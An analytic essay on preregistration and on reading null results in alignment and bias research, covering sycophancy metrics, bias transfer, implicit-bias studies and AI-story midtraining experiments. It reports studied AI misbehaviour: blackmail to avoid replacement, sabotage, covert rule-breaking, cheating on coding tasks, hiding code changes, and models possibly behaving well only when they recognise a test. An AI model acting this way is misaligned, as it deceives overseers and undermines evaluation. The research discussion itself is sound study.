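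Vague wording can also make it easier to excuse a failed prediction. In a second experiment, on "a" and "an", Li and Sreedhar had predicted that unrelated rules would stay "within noise", and had to decide at scoring time that this meant within 0.05. They chose this limit before working out the verdicts, and a stricter one would probably have changed nothing, since the scores stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. They had been more careful with the pronoun edits, writing a second scoring program from the registered text alone and checking that it agreed with the first on made-up data before they read any real results. A metric team could do the same with one made-up dataset for each row of its verdict table.

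A team could still run one unscoreable experiment after another, so the sample entry allows only one repeat. After a second failed gate, the team should report that the metric remains untested. This should give its developers little reassurance, because they still have no evidence that the score responds to sycophancy.

### Eight questions or forty-eight

Choosing the questions after seeing the answers can greatly change the measured effect. In the original study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o (Betley et al., 2025), according to Schreiber and Goldstein, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%.

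Part of such a gap can be luck. Suppose a model has the same 6% chance of giving a misaligned answer to each of 48 questions, and answers each one ten times. The eight questions with the worst results will average about 18%. With 100 answers per question, the worst eight will average about 10%, because luck matters much less in a large sample. The rest of the gap comes from real differences between questions. When a gap comes from such differences, the 20% may be a good estimate for those eight questions but a poor guide to how the model behaves in general.

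A selected effect can also lead to a null result in a later study. Suppose another team takes the 20% as its predicted change and designs an experiment with a standard error of 5 points, which gives it 98% power to detect a 20-point rise. If scores on its own, more ordinary questions rise by only 6 points, its power is 22%. The team will then probably get a null result and may wrongly blame its benchmark.

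The scoring rule offers similar choices. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that most studies of emergent misalignment use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, and that the resulting rates depend on the judge and its cut-offs. Its benchmark counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. To test whether the choice of cut-offs matters, the researchers compared model rankings under 15 combinations. A critic who wanted a null result could search those 15 for one that showed no change. Naming one combination in advance prevents this, and reporting the others shows how much the cut-offs matter.

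### Does preregistration suit this research?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the main archive of language-technology research that mentioned preregistration. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, in which the sceptic makes most of the stronger points.

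The sceptic first objects that much of the field's best work is exploratory. For example, a study of multilingual BERT, an early language model, found that the model's knowledge transferred between languages, especially similar ones. The researchers could hardly have listed such findings in advance. Both papers agree that exploratory work need not be registered. But if registration comes to be seen as a sign of quality, supervisors may steer students away from exploring. That worry seems fair for the field as a whole, but it applies less here, because someone who trains a model to see whether a score falls already has a hypothesis.

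Exploration beforehand can still undermine a registration. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates looking at his patients first and then registering only the hypothesis that seems to be doing well. A critic could likewise try six benchmarks in private and register a test of the one that looked worst. The sample entry therefore has a line for pilot runs, although readers have to trust the team to fill it in honestly.

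For a metric, a negative result is usually easier to establish than a positive one. The sceptic also argues that negative results are inherently harder, because one setting is enough to show that a technique helps, while showing that it doesn't would mean trying every setting. But a developer who says that a benchmark measures sycophancy is making a general claim, so one well-run experiment in which sycophancy falls and the score doesn't is a counterexample. The benchmark may still work for other models or other kinds of training, but the developer then has to say which ones.

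Søgaard and colleagues end by proposing preregistration only for research where a false result could do serious harm, such as work on legal or medical systems. They think mistakes elsewhere do little harm and other researchers correct them quickly. By that standard, tests of alignment metrics probably qualify when a developer relies on the metric to decide whether a model is safe to release. The case for preregistration is weaker when only other researchers use the metric.

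Van Miltenburg and colleagues go further than preregistration and want journals to review the plan and accept the paper before the results exist. This would especially help null results, since reviewers could not reject a paper for finding no effect. It would also slow research down, and the model under test may be out of date before the reviews arrive.

### Timestamps and broken plans

How much a registration proves depends on who keeps the record. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, predicted with unusual precision that a network's behaviour would change at 0.435, give or take 0.03. It registered this prediction as a file in the project's own repository, with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. It describes these as "local records, not a third-party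 registry". A hash shows that a file has not changed since an outsider saw the hash. If no outsider saw it before the experiment, researchers could in principle have produced the file, timestamp and hash afterwards. Li and Sreedhar kept their registrations in version control, which has much the same weakness, although they released the frozen document and the code for inspection.

A public registry shows when a plan was registered, but van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a dishonest researcher from registering several plans, or a study that is already finished. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the second problem. The researchers developed their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on AsPredicted in March 2026, and committed to testing it on models released later. They used Grok 4.20, the first eligible model,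 for the confirmatory test. A team testing a metric could similarly register its predictions before an open model is released, then fine-tune that model.

Researchers also depart from their plans. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, registered eight hypotheses about whether language models withhold medical information that patients need, and published a table comparing the plan with what happened. These are some of the differences:

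| Registered plan | What Gringras did |
|---|---|
| Apply the main scoring method to every response in the main run, and use no pilot data | Used 785 scores, 540 of them from a pilot |
| Give the models no system prompt | Told them "You are a helpful AI assistant" |
| For the first hypothesis, average the scores by scenario and leave out empty responses | Used individual responses and gave empty ones the worst score |
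| Revise the main scoring method if it agreed too little with physicians | Did not run this check |

The third change affected the result for GPT-5.2. In the analysis as run, all six models omitted significantly more than the registered threshold allowed. Under the registered analysis, only five did. The exception was GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08), which had often returned nothing. Gringras reports both versions.

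The missing check is more serious because it was effectively a validity gate. Only seven responses had scores from both the main method, which used Claude Opus 4.6, and the two physicians. Claude's average score for harmful omissions was 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. The sample is tiny and the physicians used a more lenient rubric, but these figures give little reason to think the method would have passed.

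*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies of a language model, has a much stricter policy. Its fourth registration specified that after any recorded deviation, every claim would become "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. This policy removes any temptation to call a deviation harmless, but a minor deviation rules out verdicts just as a serious one does. For most metric tests, it is probably enough to publish both analyses and withhold the verdict if they disagree or if the team skipped a gate.

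Gringras ran the registered statistical test for five of the eight hypotheses, although on data that departed from the plan. One of the five was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between their answers to doctors and their answers to patients. The rank correlation was 0.10 (p = 0.475), with a 90% interval from −0.79 to 0.85. With only five models, a significant result would have required a correlation above 0.90. Gringras reports that the prediction found no support and that the test had little power. Registering the test could not make up for having so few models, and the result is not evidence for or against the prediction.

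## What an informative null counts against

Suppose the fine-tuned models in the sycophancy experiment give in less often in the 300 conversations, the checks for side effects pass, the benchmark score has room to fall, and the experiment has 95% power, but the score stays at 30%. Unless this is the one time in twenty that the experiment misses a real change, the researchers believed something false, though not necessarily about the benchmark.

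The benchmark may indeed fail to measure sycophancy, which is the possibility the researchers set out to test.

The benchmark may instead be accurate and the researchers' theory wrong. Suppose the benchmark tests how the model grades weak essays, while the training and the conversations concern disputes about facts. The researchers predicted a lower score because they assumed that giving in to objections and overpraising essays both come from the same eagerness to please. If these are separate habits, training can reduce the first without changing the second, and both measurements are right. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the null then counts against a link in the nomological network rather than against either test.

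A third possibility is that the training changed the model only in settings like the training examples. The benchmark might indeed test whether the model gives in on facts, but in a task where the model is an agent for a manager who wants a wrong figure in a report. A model that has learned to stick to the facts in chat may still include the wrong figure. In that case the benchmark is fine, and the mistake was to believe that the training had made the model less sycophantic in general.

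A wrong theory and a narrow change are easy to confuse, because people can always say that sycophancy in chat and sycophancy in agents are two different constructs. In practice, they differ in what to measure next. In the table, "the outcome" means whatever the metric should be measuring.

| Further evidence | If the metric is at fault | If the theory is wrong | If the change was narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
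| A different measure of the outcome, in the same setting | Moves | Stays flat | Stays flat |
| The metric, after training aimed directly at the outcome | Stays flat | Moves | Moves |
| The manipulation check, repeated in the metric's setting | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Suppose the three explanations are equally likely after the null, and the researchers have people mark the model's essay comments for flattery. If the metric is at fault, this measure should show a fall about 80% of the time. Otherwise it should show one only 5% of the time, by false alarm. If it stays flat, the probability that the metric is at fault drops from 33% to

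0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.95 + 0.95) ≈ 10%

The probability of each of the other two explanations rises to 45%. More measures of the outcome would not separate them. To do that, the researchers would have to repeat the check in the benchmark's own setting, for example by disputing a fact with the model while it marks an essay.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

A study of gender and identity bias provides almost clear-cut evidence against a theory. Many researchers had warned that stereotypes in a pretrained language model would carry over into systems built from it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, called this the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. They changed the model's bias before fine-tuning ("upstream") and measured how much the bias of the fine-tuned model changed ("downstream").

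They fine-tuned the model for two tasks. One was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. Downstream bias was the rate at which the model correctly identified, say, surgeons whose biographies originally used "she", divided by the rate for surgeons whose biographies originally used "he". The other task was to flag toxic comments, using almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Bias in this task was how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with its usual rate of false alarms.

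For occupations, they measured upstream bias by filling in sentences such as "she is a nurse" and calculating

bias = log(p(she) ÷ π(she)) − log(p(he) ÷ π(he))

Here p is the probability the model gives the sentence, and π is the probability it gives the same sentence with the occupation hidden. Dividing by π corrects for the model's general preference for one pronoun. For identity terms, the model completed sentences such as "my gay friend is ...", and the score measured how negative its 20 most likely words were.

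Some of their interventions were drastic. They added random noise to the model's word embeddings, and in one condition they skipped pretraining altogether and started from random weights. They averaged the results of these randomized interventions over ten trials. They also used a debiasing algorithm called SentDebias, which finds the directions v₁ to v_k that capture bias in the embeddings and subtracts each embedding's component along them:

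new h = h − γ × Σ ⟨h, v_j⟩ v_j

The standard setting is γ = 1, and Steed and colleagues went up to 50.

To see whether the pattern of bias had survived, they correlated the biases of the altered model with those of the unaltered one, across occupations or identity terms:

| Change to the model | Occupations, upstream | Occupations, downstream | Toxic comments, upstream | Toxic comments, downstream |
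|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | Not reported | Not reported |

Without pretraining, the upstream pattern for occupations disappeared, but the downstream pattern was nearly the same as before. Uniform noise barely affected the upstream pattern but disturbed the downstream one more than any other change did.

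A correlation doesn't measure the size of the biases, so it would still be 1 if an intervention had halved every one of them. But the sizes barely changed for occupations either. The system was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one at every setting of SentDebias.

The toxic comments were a partial exception. Adding noise or skipping pretraining moved the median bias modestly towards zero, although the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. Some of that improvement may be a side effect of damage to the system, since its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4% without pretraining, although uniform noise lowered it by only about a percentage point.

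### Why the theory takes most of the blame

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in word embeddings and attributed it to the metric, WEAT. Steed and colleagues anticipated that objection to their own work, so they chose upstream measures that agree with real employment statistics. For toxic comments, they repeated the analysis with a second measure and got similar results.

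The untrained model is a better answer than either of these. A model with random weights has learned no stereotypes, so it has no upstream bias by any measure. The change can't have been narrow either, because nothing from pretraining remained. After fine-tuning, this model showed almost the same disparities between occupations as the pretrained one. An employer using the system would care about exactly this gap in recognition rates, so the downstream measure is also hard to fault, and the null result counts against the theory instead.

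SentDebias alone would have been much weaker evidence. It lowered the upstream score, but it might have done so by hiding the stereotypes from the sentence templates without removing them, in which case an unchanged downstream result would not have been surprising.

Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Someone with only those figures would have thought the theory was doing well. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause, namely that the same stereotypes appear in the pretraining text and in the fine-tuning data. They tested this with a regression, which for occupations was

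log(downstream bias) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies in the occupation + adjustments for sentence template and model

Across the pretrained models, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the downstream ratio. Reducing upstream bias by 0.3, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the wrong direction. In the unaltered model, upstream bias alone explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias, and adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50%.

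The regression is less decisive for toxic comments. A 10% rise in how often an identity term appeared in toxic comments was associated with a 6.3% rise in false alarms, compared with 3.7% for a one-standard-deviation rise in upstream bias. But in the unaltered model, the coefficient for upstream bias stayed at 0.57 when the researchers added the share of toxic mentions to the regression. If the fine-tuning data explained the original correlation, that coefficient should have shrunk.

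The rival theory also failed its simplest test. If the share of "she" biographies causes the disparities, balancing the pronouns within each occupation should reduce them. When Steed and colleagues did this, the resulting downstream biases correlated at 0.94 with the originals. They point out that the share is only a proxy, because balancing the numbers does not change how people write about male and female nurses.

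Another of their experiments shows that some bias does transfer. When they removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model ended up with nearly the same biases as before (a correlation of 0.93), while the model without pretraining did not (0.09). The pretrained model flagged the single word "gay" as toxic, which it could only have learned in pretraining after those comments were removed. This result is also a positive control, because it shows that the downstream measure can change a great deal.

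So the null refutes the strong form of the theory, in which the pretrained model mostly determines the harm, and the hope that removing bias from the model before fine-tuning will remove it from the final system. It does not show that upstream bias has no effect. The fine-tuning data in these tasks were enough to produce the disparities alone, so removing upstream bias made little difference. Upstream bias might matter more if the model were fine-tuned on a few hundred biographies instead of 400,000.

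### Implicit bias in people

Psychologists have a much larger null of this kind, and it is harder to interpret. Implicit measures infer people's associations from their performance on a task rather than by asking. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which inspired WEAT. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, Black faces and unpleasant words share a key. Many psychologists thought weakening such associations would reduce discrimination.

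*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Procedures designed to weaken associations lowered implicit scores by an average of 0.23 to 0.29 standard deviations. They had much less effect on behaviour, such as how close people chose to sit to a Black person. Of these procedures, only those that targeted the associations directly had a significant effect on behaviour, of 0.10 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.20).

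Forscher and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a procedure's effect on behaviour passes through the change in implicit score. They could do this for 63 samples, and found no sign that any of it did. (In all, 94 samples had measured behaviour.)

Before asking what this null counts against, it helps to work out how large a change the theory predicted. In these experiments, implicit scores and behaviour correlated at only 0.09. Even if that whole correlation were causal, lowering the implicit score by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by

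0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

A single experiment would need about 37,000 people in each group to detect the predicted effect with 80% power. Measurement error makes both figures too low, but even twice the predicted effect would be very small.

Defenders of implicit measures expect them to correlate more strongly with behaviour when researchers measure the behaviour well. In *Understanding Implicit Bias*, Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski cite a correlation of 0.37 from studies that used a standard IAT, graded the behaviour instead of recording a yes or no, and matched it closely to the attitude. That correlation would predict a change of about 0.09. The observed effect of 0.10 is compatible with this prediction, but its interval also includes 0.02. The small change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence against the theory, and most of the evidence against it comes from the mediation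 analysis.

### Four explanations and three targets

Forscher and colleagues offered four explanations for their result:

- The tasks and the behaviours may have been too loosely related.
- Something else that the procedures changed may have cancelled out the effect.
- The measurements may have been poor.
- The associations may have no effect on behaviour.

On the last of these, they suggest that an association could be a "scar" left by a society that keeps pairing certain ideas. It would then correlate with discrimination without causing it.

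Only that explanation counts against the theory itself. Poor measurement counts against the metrics, both the IAT and the measures of behaviour. People can change their IAT score without changing their associations, and participants in some of the studies were told to fake it. In Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, Lai compares this to moving the mercury in a thermometer without heating the room. The behavioural measures were often weak too. Many recorded a single act, such as one choice of seat, and followed no standard procedure.

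That criticism does not apply to all the behavioural measures, because at least some of them could detect a change. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations, although they had almost no effect on implicit scores (0.05). But six is a small number, and the tasks in those studies may have been better than most.

There is also a good case that the changes were too narrow. Only 17 of the samples, or 3.0%, involved a procedure that lasted more than one session. Forscher and colleagues mention a series of experiments on nine procedures that all lowered implicit scores immediately but had little or no effect days later. A shift that lasts for one laboratory session may never affect a hiring decision. And 81.8% of the samples consisted entirely of university students, so the result may not hold for other people. The student samples are a reason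 for caution but don't explain the null result, because nobody has shown that students' associations influence their behavior less than other people's do.

Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical “Anomalies”?*, reply that the null is unsurprising because no psychological measure reflects a single process, so a procedure can lower an IAT score through a process unrelated to the behaviour. They also reject the logic of the mediation analysis. Pressing a key quickly is itself a behaviour, they say, and two behaviours can depend on the same attitude without one causing the other.

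The point about mediation seems right, but it can't explain the whole result. If both behaviours depend on one attitude and the procedure changed that attitude, both should have changed, as Gawronski and colleagues accept. So their defence depends on the claim that the procedures often changed the score without changing the attitude. In the terms used for language models, the manipulation check was invalid. This claim protects the theory, but it also implies that many of the experiments that measured behaviour never really tested it.

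Forscher and colleagues conclude that their data don't show which explanation is correct. To find out, researchers would need to change associations strongly and for weeks, confirm the change with more than one implicit task, and then use several well-designed measures of behaviour. The evidence does count against the narrower practical claim that a short exercise which lowers people's IAT scores will noticeably change how they act.

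### Training on stories about AI

Both of those studies tested whether changing one thing changes another. A recent pair of experiments on language models raises the question of breadth. They were motivated by the worry that models learn from science fiction and safety research that AI systems misbehave, and then misbehave themselves.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. They had generated 2,671 scenarios from articles and other sources, and the rest from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered only the first group, with about 2,800 documents of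 each kind per scenario.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios they did not cover. The effect of the documents about bad behaviour was small and limited to the scenarios they covered. The choice of textbook scenarios probably doesn't explain this null result, since the good documents moved the score on those scenarios by 34 points.

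Each condition had only one training run, which took about 20,000 GPU hours, and the published error bars cover only variation between prompts. If the standard deviation between seeds were 3 points, as in the sycophancy example, the drop from 45% to 9% would be far too large to be due to chance. The rise from 45% to 51% would be only 1.4 standard errors.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, followed in March 2026 with a larger and more realistic model, about the size of the commercial reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy on about 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour and another on about 230,000 of the documents about bad behaviour. Each set contained roughly 340 million tokens (pieces of words). A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which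 used reinforcement learning on maths, coding and similar problems but included no safety training. Afterwards they had similar general abilities.

On the scenarios from the earlier study, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the copy trained on good behaviour the most aligned and the copy trained on bad behaviour the least. The gaps were smaller on the textbook scenarios, and the order did not hold further from the training material.

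The two trained copies scored about the same on five of the seven tests based on chat or written scenarios. On the other two, the copy trained on good behaviour did better on a test of whether a model will blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as high as the untrained copy on all seven. The agentic tests, in which the models could break rules covertly or cheat on impossible coding problems, showed no significant difference on average.

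### Was this null informative?

OpenAI presents these as early negative results, and they fall short of most of the conditions for an informative null.

There was one run per arm, so if results varied between seeds as much as in the sycophancy example, the minimum detectable effect for any one test would be about 12 points, even with unlimited questions. Having one run per arm also weakens the result that did appear, because three models in random order would match the prediction one time in six. Using two sets of scenarios doesn't help much, because the same three models answered both.

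The only evidence that the training worked comes from questions very close to the training material. Researchers wrote the documents around the article scenarios, so better answers to those scenarios may show only that a model remembers what the AI did in the story. The textbook scenarios are a slightly more demanding check, but they have the same two-choice format. Neither set of scenarios shows that the model's general disposition changed, and without that change the chat and agentic tests would have had nothing to detect.

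All three models scored much higher on the scenarios than the models in the earlier study did. If they also started high on the other tests, documents about good behaviour could not have helped much. But high starting scores can't explain why documents about bad behaviour did no harm, since those scores had plenty of room to fall. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail also rose during reinforcement learning, so most of these tests could detect some kind of change. That change may not have been in alignment, because a model that reasons better may just be better at following a complicated instruction.

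The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. The documents describe AI systems under supervision, and one of OpenAI's examples is a story about an AI that monitors another AI's code. Training on thousands of these documents could teach a model to recognise a safety test and behave well in it, whether the AI in the stories behaved well or badly. That would hide any difference between the two trained copies and lift both above the third, which is roughly the pattern on the chat tests. OpenAI says future work should control for awareness of testing. One of its existing tests gives some evidence against this explanation, because the two trained copies also scored about the same when continuing real ChatGPT conversations, which should look less like a test.

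On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. With one run per arm and so many tests, a single reversal could easily be chance. But *Alignment Pretraining* had found something similar. After ordinary post-training, its model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Chance is less likely to explain similar results from two laboratories with different models. OpenAI says it has no good explanation, but suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour faster. If that is right, the predicted direction was wrong for half of the experiment, and comparing the two trained copies was a poor way to look for an effect.

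### What remains after the midtraining null

OpenAI's explanation is that the documents have less effect as the tests move away from the training material, and that reinforcement learning matters more. The most natural interpretation is therefore that the training didn't generalize broadly enough. A fault in the metrics would have to affect many different tests at once. The most likely such fault is the model's awareness that it is being tested, which could spoil most of them.

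Another possible explanation is that the effects exist but are too small to detect with one run per arm. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that the documents may need to come earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason to doubt both suggestions. Adding about 500 million tokens of good documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit of adding ten times as many throughout. But its model was small and had much less training afterwards than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's may need more tokens.

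The theory that models live up to what they read about AI could also be wrong, or at least wrong for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. This experiment can't show whether the theory is wrong or the training changed the models only narrowly, because the tests differed from the training material in both subject and format. Researchers could vary the two separately by turning the article scenarios into agentic tasks with the same dilemmas, and by writing two-choice questions about dilemmas that appear in none of the documents. If the effect survived new subjects but not the agentic format, the models would have learned something general about how to answer questions and little about how to act. If it survived neither change, they would probably have just memorised the stories.

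Repeating the third copy with a few new seeds, to measure the seed variance on the chat tests, would be a cheaper start.

### When the score improves and the audits do not

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the opposite problem, in which training easily changed the target score but not the wider measurements. The Anthropic researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where a model working as an agent has the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

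They began by training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to those in the test. This cut the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misalignment on a separate set of automated audits, which look for bad behaviour in a much wider range of situations.

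They then tried quite different training material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This improved results on the original test just as much with only 3 million tokens, about one twenty-eighth as many, and it also improved the audit results.

The advice training is a positive control for the audits. The audits registered an improvement after it, so the first method's null is less likely to reflect insensitive audits and counts mainly against the claim that that method made the model better behaved in general. OpenAI's null is harder to interpret, in large part because its experiment had no comparable intervention that changed scores on the chat and agentic tests by improving alignment.

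The original test became much less informative for any model trained on similar cases. It may have been a fair measure of Sonnet 4 before the training, but afterwards a low score could mean either that the model's disposition had improved or that the questions were familiar. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

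Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Those models can't improve on that score, so the test can't show whether further training helps. Later work on Anthropic's research blog looked at other simulated workplaces and found AI agents doing things such as altering records and hiding a change to code.

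Like OpenAI, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents, but they got a better result. They used documents discussing Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and stories about admirable AI characters. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail. In smaller models, the improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's null result therefore can't count against training on documents in general.

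It is hard to say which difference between the two experiments mattered. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and described a particular character, while OpenAI's mostly recounted what some AI did in a given scenario. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also aimed to make the models harmless, while OpenAI's taught reasoning and had no safety component. Someone could find out by pairing each set of documents with each kind of reinforcement learning and running several seeds for each of the four combinations.
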